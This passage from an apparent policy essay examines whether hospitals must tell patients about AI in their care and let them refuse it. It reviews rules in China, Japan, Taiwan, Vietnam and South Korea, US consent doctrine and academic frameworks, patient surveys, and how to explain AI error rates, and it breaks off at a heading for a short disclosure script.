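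The question drew public attention in China in November 2026, when someone posted a video of a relative's appointment for high blood pressure. The doctor was reading an AI chat while asking questions, and the person filming accused the doctor of relying on AI for the prescription. Legal Daily's *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (roughly, "Clarifying the legal boundaries of AI diagnosis and treatment"), a review of the press reaction, found that China still had too few dedicated rules on the subject. Many hospitals had no policy that distinguished specialised medical systems from chatbots for the general public.

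The commentators quoted in Legal Daily wanted the law to state that AI only assists doctors and to define how doctors must check its output. They also wanted AI platforms to give notice and get explicit consent before using patients' data to improve their models. None of the proposals would require the doctor in the video to tell the patient that she was consulting a chatbot, although the family's complaint began with this issue.

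The rules are clearer when software communicates with the patient directly. According to Chambers, Chinese rules require AI-generated content to carry visible labels that alert the public and hidden labels in the file's data. Chatbots that talk to patients must also meet national standards on notifying users. As in California, a patient in China may therefore have a firmer right to know that a chatbot wrote to her than that a program read her scan.

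### The draft guide on AI in health care

On 11 June 2026, TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published draft guidelines on the security of AI applications for comment. According to LexisNexis China's summary, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), physicians would make the decisions, with AI as an auxiliary tool, and would have to review and confirm any diagnosis or treatment plan that AI suggests. Patients should learn how much AI is involved in their diagnosis and treatment, and would have the right to refuse AI-assisted services.

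According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), China's August 2026 ethics guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging also leave the final diagnosis to doctors, but their consent rule protects research participants.

Disclosing the "extent" of AI use means saying more than that AI was used. The woman with the cough would learn that a program marked her X-ray first and that a radiologist then examined it and wrote the report. If the program had issued the result and the radiologist had only signed it, she would have to be told that instead.

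How well the right to refuse "AI-assisted services" protects patients would depend on what the hospital must do after a refusal. In a rural clinic that uses AI because it has no specialist, a patient who refuses may have to travel or wait. Unless the final text requires the clinic to arrange an alternative, refusing AI could mean going without the service.

Comments closed on 24 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the committee has since adopted a final version. A hospital that wants to follow the guide should check the committee's website before copying the June wording into its own policy.

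Even a final version would have limited legal weight. The draft general part of the same series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) ("Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards"), describes these guides as standards-related technical documents that the committee's secretariat issues to publicise standards and offer practical guidance. The committee's related guide on AI ethics, published in May, "does not create new rules", according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. So a hospital would not break the law merely by departing from the health care guide.

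A patient's lawyer could still cite the health care guide as evidence of what a careful hospital tells its patients, though a court would be free to disagree. The statistics centre of the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, helped draft the general part, so the series is not the work of computer security specialists alone.

### Zhang's four levels of disclosure

Zhang proposes to settle the dispute by varying the duty to inform according to the kind of AI used. The scheme has four levels, based on how independently the system makes clinical decisions and how much it changes the doctor-patient relationship.

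| Level | Role of the doctor | What the patient is owed | Zhang's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Makes every decision | At most a routine mention that AI helps with the work | Software that turns speech into medical records |
| Advisor | Reviews the AI's suggestions and decides | Notice of the AI's involvement and its uncertainty, and the reasons for following or rejecting it | Stroke-imaging platform |
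| Collaborative | Shapes decisions jointly with the AI | An explanation of how doctor and AI work together, and of what remains uncertain | Intensive care system that predicts crises and proposes drugs |
| Autonomous | Authorises beforehand, supervises, can take over | Disclosure of risks and limits, specific authorisation in advance, and a right to refuse | Highly automated surgical robot |

The scheme is attractive because it reserves AI-specific consent for systems that act on their own, so patients don't have to sit through long explanations of tools such as dictation software. Like the five-level scheme of Koliou and colleagues, it ties safeguards to what a tool does in practice. However, it is an academic proposal and is not legally binding.

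Its lowest level is the least convincing. Zhang describes routine disclosure at this level but elsewhere writes that the doctor need not mention a voice transcription system at all. Yet when discussing a Californian lawsuit against the hospital group Sharp HealthCare over an ambient scribe, Zhang concludes that patients should learn where their recordings go and agree to this separately. A hospital that ranked its systems only by their clinical independence would therefore tell patients least about transcription, even though it may be one of their main concerns. The hospital also needs to consider what happens to patients' data.

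Zhang writes that at the upper levels, a doctor working with collaborative AI no longer has the final say, but the TC260 draft requires a physician to confirm every diagnosis and treatment plan. In the scheme's intensive care example, from a hospital in Tianjin, the infusion pump gives the drug only after a doctor has confirmed the plan, which fits the draft better than it fits Zhang's claim.

Zhang also ties legal responsibility to disclosure. A patient who has received a full explanation of a collaborative system shares responsibility for the decision, and one who has authorised an autonomous system bears the main responsibility for harm it causes within the limits she agreed to. This goes too far and could damage informed consent. The patient can't inspect the software or judge whether it suits her case, and if hearing about the risks made her liable for them, she would have good reason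 to avoid hearing about them. A hospital can use the four levels to decide what to tell patients without adopting these rules on responsibility.

### The four levels applied to a stroke

Zhang's example of advisor AI is a platform at Beijing Tiantan Hospital that analyzes CT scans of the brain after a suspected stroke. It distinguishes a bleed from a blocked artery, which is urgent because drugs that dissolve a clot can make a bleed much worse. It also outlines the bleeding, identifies its type and estimates the probability that it will grow.

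Suppose an ambulance brings in a man who has suddenly lost the use of his right arm but can still understand speech. The platform reports a bleed that is likely to grow. The doctor examines the scan, agrees, and recommends surgery.

Under Article 1219, the doctor must tell the man that he has a bleed in the brain, explain the risks of the operation and the alternatives, and obtain his explicit consent. On the narrow reading of the article, this is enough. At Zhang's advisor level, she would also tell him that a program helped to analyse the scan, that its estimate is uncertain, and that she accepts it because her own examination of the scan supports it. She would also record these reasons. This takes perhaps two sentences at the bedside and a line in the notes.

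The explanation matters more when the doctor's diagnosis differs from the program's. For example, the program may report a blocked artery while the doctor thinks she sees a small bleed. The patient must then choose a treatment while the diagnosis is in doubt, and a reasonable patient would want to know about that doubt even if both opinions came from humans. This makes the doubt material in the ordinary legal sense, so the case for disclosing it hardly depends on any theory of AI.

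Many stroke patients can't take part in such a conversation. If the man is unconscious, the doctor speaks to his close relatives. If his life is in danger and neither he nor they can give an opinion, Article 1220 of the Civil Code allows treatment to begin at once with the approval of the head of the hospital or an authorised person. In that case, the doctor should not delay the operation to disclose the use of AI, but she can still record how she used the platform and tell the man or his family afterwards.

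### Japan

In Japan, the most detailed recent statement comes from the medical profession. The Japan Medical Association's *AI に関する臨床的課題と生命倫理について* (2026) ("Clinical issues and bioethics concerning AI") is a committee's answer to a question from the association's president. It makes the doctor who uses AI responsible for disclosing its use and explaining its limits. Patients would therefore be owed notice and some explanation, much as in Alberta.

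The report is not binding and gives Japanese doctors no firm rule on notice. The duty to disclose appears in the summary of the committee's discussions, not in the fourteen formal recommendations. The recommendations do call for disclosure of where an AI system's data came from and how its performance is limited, but as a general condition for introducing AI into medicine, not as something a doctor tells each patient. The report also suggests additions to the association's code of professional ethics, last revised in 2016. The three it discusses in detail concern doctors' continuing education, the ban on treating patients without examining them, and treatments without scientific support.

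The recommendations state more firmly that the doctor bears final responsibility whether or not she used AI, and the committee wants patients and the public to understand this. They also state that decisions such as whether to attempt resuscitation and how to care for someone at the end of life must never be left to AI output. They do not give patients a right to refuse AI in other care.

The committee's reasons for protecting end-of-life conversations come partly from a British failure that did not involve AI. The Liverpool Care Pathway turned specialists' care of dying patients into a checklist, which more than 2,000 British hospitals and other facilities adopted. In 2013, an independent review recommended phasing it out after evidence of misuse. Staff without specialist experience had often misjudged who was about to die and had found it hard to talk to families. In the Japan Medical Association's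 report, the committee infers that even if death could be predicted more accurately, a doctor would still have to decide when and how to tell the patient. The analogy is imperfect because AI might reduce errors in prediction, but it supports the narrower point that a doctor can have a correct prediction and still explain it poorly.

The report also warns that ambient scribes could make doctors guarded in what they say if hospitals routinely record every consultation and keep the recordings for a long time. Asking the patient's permission would not solve this problem, because the recording affects the doctor's behaviour.

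### Taiwan

Taiwan's guidance is more practical. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引* (2026) ("Guidelines for medical institutions applying generative AI"), issued on 29 May, describes itself as non-mandatory administrative guidance. It advises hospitals and clinics to tell patients and their families, in a suitable way, how far a generative AI system is involved, what it is for and what its limits are.

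If the system talks directly with the public, the institution should disclose this without being asked. It should also warn people that the answers may be wrong and are for reference only. A health professional should confirm the answers where necessary.

The guideline has a separate rule for recording. Before a generative AI system records a consultation, staff should explain to the patient or family why the recording is necessary and how its use is limited. If the patient or family clearly refuses, staff must stop recording, and the institution may use existing recordings only for the purposes it explained. A patient in Taiwan who is uncomfortable but says nothing may therefore still be recorded. The Illinois therapy act gives patients more control because the therapist needs written agreement before starting.

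A patient can refuse to let an AI scribe record her consultation, but the guideline also doesn't give her a general right to refuse AI. For example, it doesn't entitle her to stop her doctor from using generative AI to summarise her earlier records.

Taiwan's guideline covers only part of medical AI. It excludes medical devices, which are covered by device laws, so it does not apply to an ordinary program that marks shadows on X-rays. It also excludes AI agents, which make decisions and act by themselves, such as a system that prescribes drugs autonomously. The ministry left agents out because it considers them not yet common in care and their legal position unsettled. Hospitals must still follow Taiwan's laws on personal data and medical care, and under the guideline they should check those laws before introducing a system.

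### Vietnam

Vietnam has a binding AI law, but its protections for patients mainly concern data and human control. According to a lawyer's summary published by Conventus Law, Law 134/2025/QH15 took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires stricter data protection in health care, and high-risk systems must allow a person to intervene, override them or shut them down. Organisations that break the law face fines, prosecution or claims for damages. The summary does not mention a duty for doctors to tell patients about AI or a right for patients to refuse it.

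A government circular of 10 March 2026 adds detailed ethical principles. It requires organisations to be able to explain an AI system's decisions with supporting evidence and identify who is responsible for them. In public services, a human must always make the final decision. These principles apply directly to state bodies and to others who develop, supply or use AI for public administration or public services. Everyone else is only encouraged to follow them, so a private clinic can treat the circular as advice. A public hospital is more likely to be bound, if its care counts as a public service, and should assume that it is until the authorities clarify this.

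Neither protection ensures that a patient learns about the AI. A Vietnamese hospital could keep her X-ray secure and have a radiologist check every result without telling her that it used AI.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is also binding. Unlike the Vietnamese rules, it expressly requires businesses to tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that can include medical devices and other systems used in health care.

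The Act's duty to notify users may not cover patients. The Act distinguishes users, who receive an AI product or service, from affected persons, whose life, safety or basic rights it significantly affects. When a company sells an AI image reader to a hospital, the hospital is most naturally the user and the patient is an affected person. The company then meets its duty by notifying the hospital, and the Act does not clearly require the hospital to tell the patient. If the hospital offers patients its own chatbot, the patients are the users and the hospital appears to be the business that must notify them.

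One of the Act's basic principles is that affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The woman with the cough could rely on this principle if she already knew that a program had read her X-ray. The principle doesn't specify whether she should ask the hospital or the software company, and the Act gives her no general right to have the X-ray read without AI.

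| Text | What the patient is told | Can she refuse the AI? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Civil Code, Article 1219 | Condition and measures; risks and alternatives for special care; AI disputed | No separate right; she can refuse surgery and special care | Yes |
| China, TC260 draft guide | The extent of AI involvement | Yes | No |
| Japan, medical association report | That AI is used, and its limits | No right in the recommendations | No |
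| Taiwan, ministry guideline | The scope, purpose and limits of generative AI | Only recording | No |
| Vietnam, AI law and circular | No notice specific to medical care | No right described | The law, yes; the circular, for public services |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Advance notice if she is the "user"; otherwise an explanation where possible | No general right | Yes |

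## Deciding whether to tell the patient where no law settles it

Much of what software does in a hospital falls outside any AI statute. In California, for example, nobody has to tell the woman with the cough that a program marked her X-ray. Ordinary consent law gives little guidance, because US courts have decided few relevant cases. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke explains that informed consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases. The hospital must decide for itself, and its decision will depend largely on whether it sees the software as a source the doctor consults, like a textbook, or as someone else judging the patient's case.

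### AI as one more thing the doctor consults

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumour. She explains the operation and its risks, but not that a program recommended it after analysing his age, the size of his tumour and his medical record. Cohen concludes that the doctor's silence about the program probably doesn't breach US consent law. Doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures, journal articles, what colleagues did during their training, and the results of their last thirty patients. The law doesn't require doctors to list all this, and most patients would find it odd if they did.

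A doctor often can't explain a program's reasoning, but she can still rely on it if trials or a regulator's review give her good grounds to trust it. Cohen uses a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, to test whether the missing explanation makes software different. A patient would certainly want to know that her doctor had consulted one, but mainly because the doctor has no reason to think it works. Aspirin is a closer comparison, since a doctor can sensibly recommend it without understanding how it works.

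Disclosure also has drawbacks. It takes time to explain a program well enough for a patient to judge how far to trust it, and she learns nothing from a vague line on a form. Each extra fact makes the serious risks harder to pick out, and a patient who distrusts AI may turn down good advice. These problems are small for one sentence about one program, but they add up during a hospital stay that involves dozens of programs.

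### Who or what made the judgment

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, considers a different case. A trusted doctor tells a patient that her MRI shows no tumour, and weeks later she learns that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that the algorithm's part in the judgment is a material fact under *Canterbury*, whatever its error rate, because the patient believed that a person had reasoned on her behalf. Courts already care who makes a medical judgment when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

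Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, under which doctors must acknowledge AI once it moves beyond being a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The rule requires only notice, so doctors would not have to explain how the program works, let the patient veto it, or offer care without it. This answers much of the objection about the burden of disclosure, since the woman with the cough would need to hear only a sentence. The difficulty is deciding when a program's part becomes "meaningful".

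Courts have been firm that surgeons must tell patients who will operate. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man agreed to have Dr Pirozzi remove his kidney stones, but two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated while he was off duty. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's Supreme Court required a doctor to get consent before exposing a patient to greater risk by letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation.

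Cohen finds the comparison with AI strongest where the software fully replaces the doctor's judgment and weakest where it is one input among many. Consent cases also rarely concern diagnosis, and some US states limit the duty to obtain informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures. Cohen still thinks a patient might have a claim if she went to see a famous diagnostician and a junior colleague secretly made the diagnosis. The woman with the cough is in a different position, because her radiologist examined the image and wrote the report. The comparison would fit her case well if the radiologist had approved the program's mark without properly examining the image.

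The comparison with trainees is closer in one way, because a trainee, like decision support, does part of the work under a senior doctor's supervision. But patients have a special reason to know about trainees in surgery, who are practising on their bodies. It is less clear whether patients need to know when a doctor gets help with thinking. Cohen describes a young doctor who phones his old mentor, accepts a diagnosis he doesn't fully understand, and never mentions the call to the patient. Cohen isn't sure the young doctor has done anything wrong. If he hasn't, a doctor who consults a reliable program without telling the patient may not have either.

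In radiology, the closest comparison is sending scans to an outside radiologist. This comparison supports telling the patient when only the software reads the scan, because she is then relying on a reader she doesn't know about. When the hospital's own radiologist also reads the scan, the software is more like an extra reader. Rodriguez could fairly reply that an outside radiologist holds a licence and can answer questions, so a patient has more reason to ask about software than about an outside radiologist.

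The comparisons support a duty to disclose AI that displaces a clinician's judgment, but not every program that contributes to it. Cohen similarly thinks the ethical case for disclosure is strongest when hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules stop the doctor from departing from the program's advice, and when the doctor lacks good evidence that the advice is sound. He also thinks the legal claim is stronger when a hospital adopted the program to cut costs, because courts have sometimes required doctors to disclose financial interests that could affect their judgment.

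### Whether a safe system still needs disclosure

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes warn patients about three risks of AI: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the program's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, replies that doctors do nothing wrong if they don't tell patients about decision support. Hatherley's argument covers only programs that stop learning once they are in use.

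Hatherley thinks the danger from cyberattacks is exaggerated. Attackers who feed false data to medical AI mostly want to defraud insurers, and nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. Unreliability and bias are real problems, but the hospital should correct them or stop using the program. If it only tells patients about them, it shifts its responsibility onto people who can't inspect the software. Hatherley also sees a double standard, since doctors don't warn patients about their own racial and other biases.

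The worry about responsibility is realistic, as shown by Zhang's proposal, described in the previous section, to make informed patients share liability. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) share this worry in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they want hospitals to establish that AI is safe, effective and fair before deciding which choices to put to patients.

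Disclosure can still be useful when a program has been well tested. Doctors explain a drug's side effects even though regulators approved it only after trials. It can also be right to keep using an imperfect program. Cohen imagines breast cancer software trained on too few Black women, so that its advice is less accurate for them but still better than the alternative. Withdrawing it to protect these women would harm them. He suggests that the doctor could tell them about the weaker evidence and ask whether they want to use the software, as she would with a drug proven only against a different cancer.

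Programs can also contain value judgments. Hatherley's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long they were likely to prolong life, though some patients care more about quality of life. He answers that textbooks contain values too, and that such values do little harm if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options properly. This condition is demanding, and a doctor who meets it by explaining that the ranking puts length of life first, and asking whether the patient agrees, has in effect told her about the program.

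Honesty is another reason to tell patients. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that a doctor should mention AI if it matters to her patient, even if most people wouldn't care and the law doesn't require it. But the patient may not think to ask, and the doctor may not know that it matters. Mello's slides *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* add a practical reason, which is that the use of AI will come out anyway if the patient later sues.

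### How far a patient may refuse

In 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley describes a weak version, which covers only care that AI plans or performs entirely, and a strong version, which covers any care that involves AI. In practice, the strong version would require telling patients when AI is involved.

Ploug and Holm base the right to refuse AI on a broader right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient might worry that AI will come to outperform doctors, that a few companies will control diagnosis, or that AI will take over important institutions. The right doesn't depend on her fearing for her own health. Hatherley objects that the broader right would let patients refuse far too much. His example is managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs. Many Americans have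 had reasonable concerns about it, but this doesn't entitle them to care outside it. He adds that once machine learning is built into X-ray and MRI machines, hospitals would need a second set of equipment for patients who refuse. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could then demand less AI instead of none.

The objection about equipment is convincing for an MRI machine but not for an ambient scribe, since a doctor can type her own notes. A hospital can decide system by system. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns large language models (the technology behind chatbots), offers a better basis for refusal than fear of the future. It finds no unrestricted right to choose a doctor's thinking aids, but gives more weight to a refusal that protects a specific interest. A patient's data might go to an outside company, for example, or the model might not have been tested on people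 like her. Santangelo and colleagues would respect a refusal if there is a clinically reasonable alternative that doesn't cause unjustified delay or worse care.

### Sorting systems by harm and choice

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, JAMA, 2025) sets out the most widely discussed middle position. It proposes that hospitals assess two things for each tool. The first is the risk of physical harm, which depends on how likely the tool's errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be. The second is whether patients can meaningfully act on knowing that the tool is being used, either by opting out or by changing what they do in their own interest.

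| | Patient can act on the information | Patient cannot act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk of physical harm | Consent | Notice |
| Lower risk of physical harm | Notice | Neither |

The framework covers tools that a human oversees. It leaves out autonomous AI because such AI was rare in health care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), so it gives hospitals no guidance on autonomous prescribers.

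One reason to tell patients when AI drafts an email that a clinician reviews is that they can act on the information. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* quotes the argument that a patient who knows how the email was written "may be more likely to question something that seems odd". *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* makes a similar case for scans, because an informed patient can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors.

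*Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary on the framework, objects mainly to its reliance on human oversight. The framework counts a tool as low-risk if clinicians will probably catch its errors, yet Mello and her co-authors concede that time pressure, automation bias and unfamiliarity with a tool can prevent clinicians from doing so. A hospital that has never measured how well its clinicians catch errors may choose "neither" simply because it requires no work. The commentary cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. The weakness is serious, but a hospital can reduce it by giving patients notice until it has measured how often clinicians miss errors.

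The commentary also questions whether patients already overwhelmed by information can check AI's work. That doubt is justified for a technical nursing summary, but a patient needs no training to notice that an email refers to the wrong knee.

The hospital partly controls whether patients can act. If it stops offering an opt-out, a high-risk tool may move from the consent group to the notice group even though the tool is no safer. The hospital should therefore consider the alternatives it could reasonably offer, not just those it offers now.

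Health care organisations can make their use of an AI tool public without telling each patient about it. According to the Greenwall Foundation, Mello and her colleagues want these organisations to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it. A public list of AI systems, with a sentence on what each one does, would be a simple start.

### What patients say they want

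In the Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, Yam and colleagues found that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. The share who wanted to be told was 81% when AI makes a diagnosis, 80% when it explains lab results, 72% when it takes notes and 64% when it orders prescription refills. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI that reads scans, makes diagnoses or explains results. The sample represents the adult population, so these are the best available figures for the United States.

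Interest was higher still at a single radiology centre, where Briody, Singh and colleagues found that 96% of questionnaire respondents wanted to know if AI interpreted their images (*Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*). Most also wanted to give consent, either in writing (53.4%) or verbally (33.6%). Participation was voluntary, so people who care about the subject may have been more likely to take part.

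In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) used an online questionnaire to ask 51 prostate cancer patients at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium, whether they would accept AI. They did not ask whether the patients wanted to be told about it. The questionnaire described a hypothetical program that would combine blood tests, medical history and an MRI scan to judge whether a man needed a biopsy. Of the 51 men, 45.1% would use such tools, 45.1% were uncertain and 9.8% would not. Among the 28 who were uncertain or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human contact and 48% about responsibility for errors.

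The researchers then held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and 11 physicians. Some patients wanted more information so they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their doctor. The sample is small and from one hospital, but the split is a reason to offer patients a short explanation and let them ask for more.

In three online focus groups at the Texas Medical Center, clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about notifying patients when AI is used in their care (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*). The groups met in May and June 2025, before the state's disclosure duty for diagnostic AI took effect. The 19 participants included clinicians, developers and administrators, but only two patient advocates, both in the same group of eight, so the study cannot show how common this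 disagreement is.

### What preferences can show about materiality

Patients may want to know facts that aren't material to their decision. Most people in the Pew survey wanted to hear about AI that schedules appointments, but hardly any reasonable patient would decline an operation because software had booked it. Survey respondents can also say yes to every question without having to go through the disclosures, which would take up a patient's limited time and attention.

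Hatherley discusses a stricter test from the legal scholar Jessica Findley and her co-authors, who count a fact as likely to be material if disclosing it would lead many patients to change their decisions. They expect the use of AI to meet this test. Hatherley replies that studies have shown that people distrust algorithms, but have not shown that they distrust doctors who use them. He also argues that even if disclosure did change many patients' decisions, that would not be enough to create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would still have no duty to disclose his sexuality.

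The example shows that a count of patients' views can't determine what doctors must disclose. But the comparison with AI is weak, because a doctor's sexuality doesn't affect the quality of care, while a program's errors do. Under *Canterbury*, a fact can also be material without proof that it would change patients' minds.

Cohen suggests an experiment that would give better evidence than a survey. Researchers would describe the same medical recommendation to two groups, mention AI to only one, and compare how many people in each group accept it. In 2020 he knew of no published study that did exactly this. The results might not last, because patients' reactions will change as AI becomes familiar, and how familiar it becomes depends partly on whether doctors tell patients about it. Someone would still have to judge which reactions are reasonable.

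Surveys show that doctors can't assume their patients are indifferent to the use of AI in their care. The findings should also prompt doctors to notice what matters to each patient, which is relevant under *Montgomery* too.

### Seven questions, in order

A hospital that has checked the law can work through the following questions for each system. Safety comes first because telling a patient about a bad system doesn't make it acceptable.

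1. Is there good evidence that the system works for patients like this one? If not, the hospital should not use it in ordinary care. If the evidence is weaker for her group but the system is still better than the alternative, the doctor should tell her so and ask whether she wants to use it.
2. Has the patient asked about AI, or shown that it matters to her? If so, she should get a truthful answer, whatever the remaining questions suggest.
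3. Does the system communicate with her, record her, or send her data somewhere she wouldn't expect? If so, staff should tell her, and ask permission for the recording or the new use of data.
4. Does a clinician examine the case herself, with the time and freedom to disagree with the system? If not, the patient should know how much depends on it.
5. Could an error seriously harm the patient before anyone catches it? If so, or if nobody knows, she should be told.
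6. If question 4 or 5 calls for disclosure, is there a reasonable alternative without the system? If so, the hospital should offer it and ask for her agreement where the risk is serious. If not, it should give notice and not present this as a choice.
7. Does nothing so far call for disclosure? Then an entry on a public list is enough.

### A scribe, a worklist sorter, a risk score and a chatbot

The table applies the main positions to four systems. Most of the entries are inferences from the authors' general rules.

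| System | Hatherley | Rodriguez | Mello and colleagues | The seven questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Not covered | Probably no notice | Consent | Permission to record |
| Worklist sorter | No duty | Unclear | Notice or neither | Public list; notice if delay could cause serious harm |
| Cancer risk score | No duty | Notice | Notice or consent | Notice, as part of explaining the recommendation |
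| Patient-facing chatbot | Not covered | Notice if it gives medical judgments | Not covered if unsupervised | Notice at the start, with a way to reach a person |

An ambient scribe drafts a note and doesn't normally diagnose, so the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would probably not apply to it. Mello's slides nevertheless include a sample consent form for a scribe, taken from the JAMA article. The recording is a better reason to ask permission than the risk of physical harm, which is usually low if the doctor corrects the note. Question 3 is therefore enough to decide the matter, without an estimate of that risk.

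A worklist sorter moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. Rodriguez mentions such programs among those that guide radiologists' attention, but the radiologist still reads every scan, so it is debatable whether they take a meaningful part in the diagnosis. Whether to tell the patient should depend on how long scans wait. If radiologists read everything the same day, a scan in the wrong place will rarely cause harm, and a public list is enough. If routine scans wait for weeks, a tumour that the program missed could grow in the meantime, and a patient who knows this can follow up on her result. The hospital should also set a maximum wait for every scan, because that would protect her better than a notice would.

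The positions disagree most about the cancer risk score. Suppose a program like the one in the Liège study estimates that a man has a low risk of serious prostate cancer, and his doctor advises against a biopsy. On Hatherley's view, the doctor needs to discuss the options but not the program. Rodriguez would require her to mention the program because it contributed to the judgment. The Mello framework points towards asking for consent unless the doctor is likely to catch the program's errors, because a missed cancer is a serious harm and the man could still choose a biopsy.

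Telling the patient about the score is the better choice here, because it is a large part of the reason for the doctor's advice. The doctor can tell him that a program rated his risk as low, that it sometimes misses cancers, and that she agrees after looking at his scan and blood tests. He can then decide whether a small chance of a missed cancer worries him more than the biopsy does. Asking him to sign a separate consent form for the program would add little, unless the score alone determines who is offered a biopsy.

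The case for telling the patient is clearest with a chatbot, because it may give her advice that no clinician has seen. That makes it unlike a textbook that a doctor consults. The patient should know from the start that she is dealing with software, and should have an easy way to reach a person. If she could get an answer another way, her choice to use the chatbot counts as agreement.

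## Telling the patient, recording the answer and handling refusal

When a hospital decides that a patient should be told about an AI system, someone has to explain it, usually in a visit with little time to spare. The radiologist may never meet the patient, so the explanation has to come from an appointment letter, the radiographer who takes the image, or the patient's own doctor.

Patients in the focus groups of *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to hear about AI before anyone used it on them, early enough to think it over. One patient in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* would have liked a line about it in the invitation, before being taken into a room "where there's no turning back". Others in that study thought written information was unnecessary and likely to cause worry.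 A reasonable compromise is to include one sentence about AI in the invitation and have a short conversation on the day with patients who need one.

### What to say, and in what order

The clinician should start by explaining what the system does for this patient, for example, "A program checks your X-ray for signs of lung cancer." "We use AI in imaging" is too general to explain that.

Clinicians should also explain how they use the system, because this affects how far patients trust the result. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 489 members of the German public imagined four visits to an eye doctor. They trusted the decision less when the software suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the image (5.00 against 5.37 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment with 570 people,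 this difference appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the software's suggestion together, but not when she assessed the image herself first. Clinicians should therefore tell patients truthfully whether they assess the image before seeing the software's output. A radiologist who always sees the software's marks first can't claim otherwise to reassure the patient.

Error rates are harder to explain. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, suggest telling patients that a system is 97% accurate overall but may be less reliable for people over 75. The warning about age is useful. The 97% figure is of little use for a rare disease, because a program that called every scan clear would be 99% accurate if one patient in a hundred had cancer. Patients need to know how often the program misses the disease in people who have it and how often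 it flags people who don't.

Both numbers depend on what the researchers count. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram-reading program on past scans of 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). It caught 91% of the cancers that the original screening had found. When the researchers also counted cancers that came to light over the next 39 months, the program caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%. These results are clearer to a patient as counts per 1,000 women. The program correctly flagged about nine cancers and raised about 56 false alarms, while the first human reader caught seven or eight cancers and raised about 47 false alarms.

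Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences in performance between the program and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, though some groups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion. If a woman from one of those groups asks whether the program performs as well as the first reader for women like her, the correct answer is that this is not yet known.

A published figure may also be wrong for the patient's hospital. The program flagged 6.5% of women in the historical scans. When the researchers ran it live at two London services, without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% until they adjusted its threshold. A hospital should give patients its own figures if it has them, and otherwise tell them where the figures come from.

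The patient should next hear about the alternatives, such as a reading without the program, and how much time or accuracy she would lose with each. Then she should hear where her image or recording goes, who can see it and how long they keep it. If the company wants to use it for research or to train its software, that is a separate request.

The patient's own questions come last, and the clinician needs to answer them even if that means finding out the answer first. In the focus groups, one person wanted to know whether the AI had found something, and another asked how the data was processed and how accurate the tool was. Some people have no questions. One prostate patient interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he never asks about.

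### A script of 60 to 90 seconds

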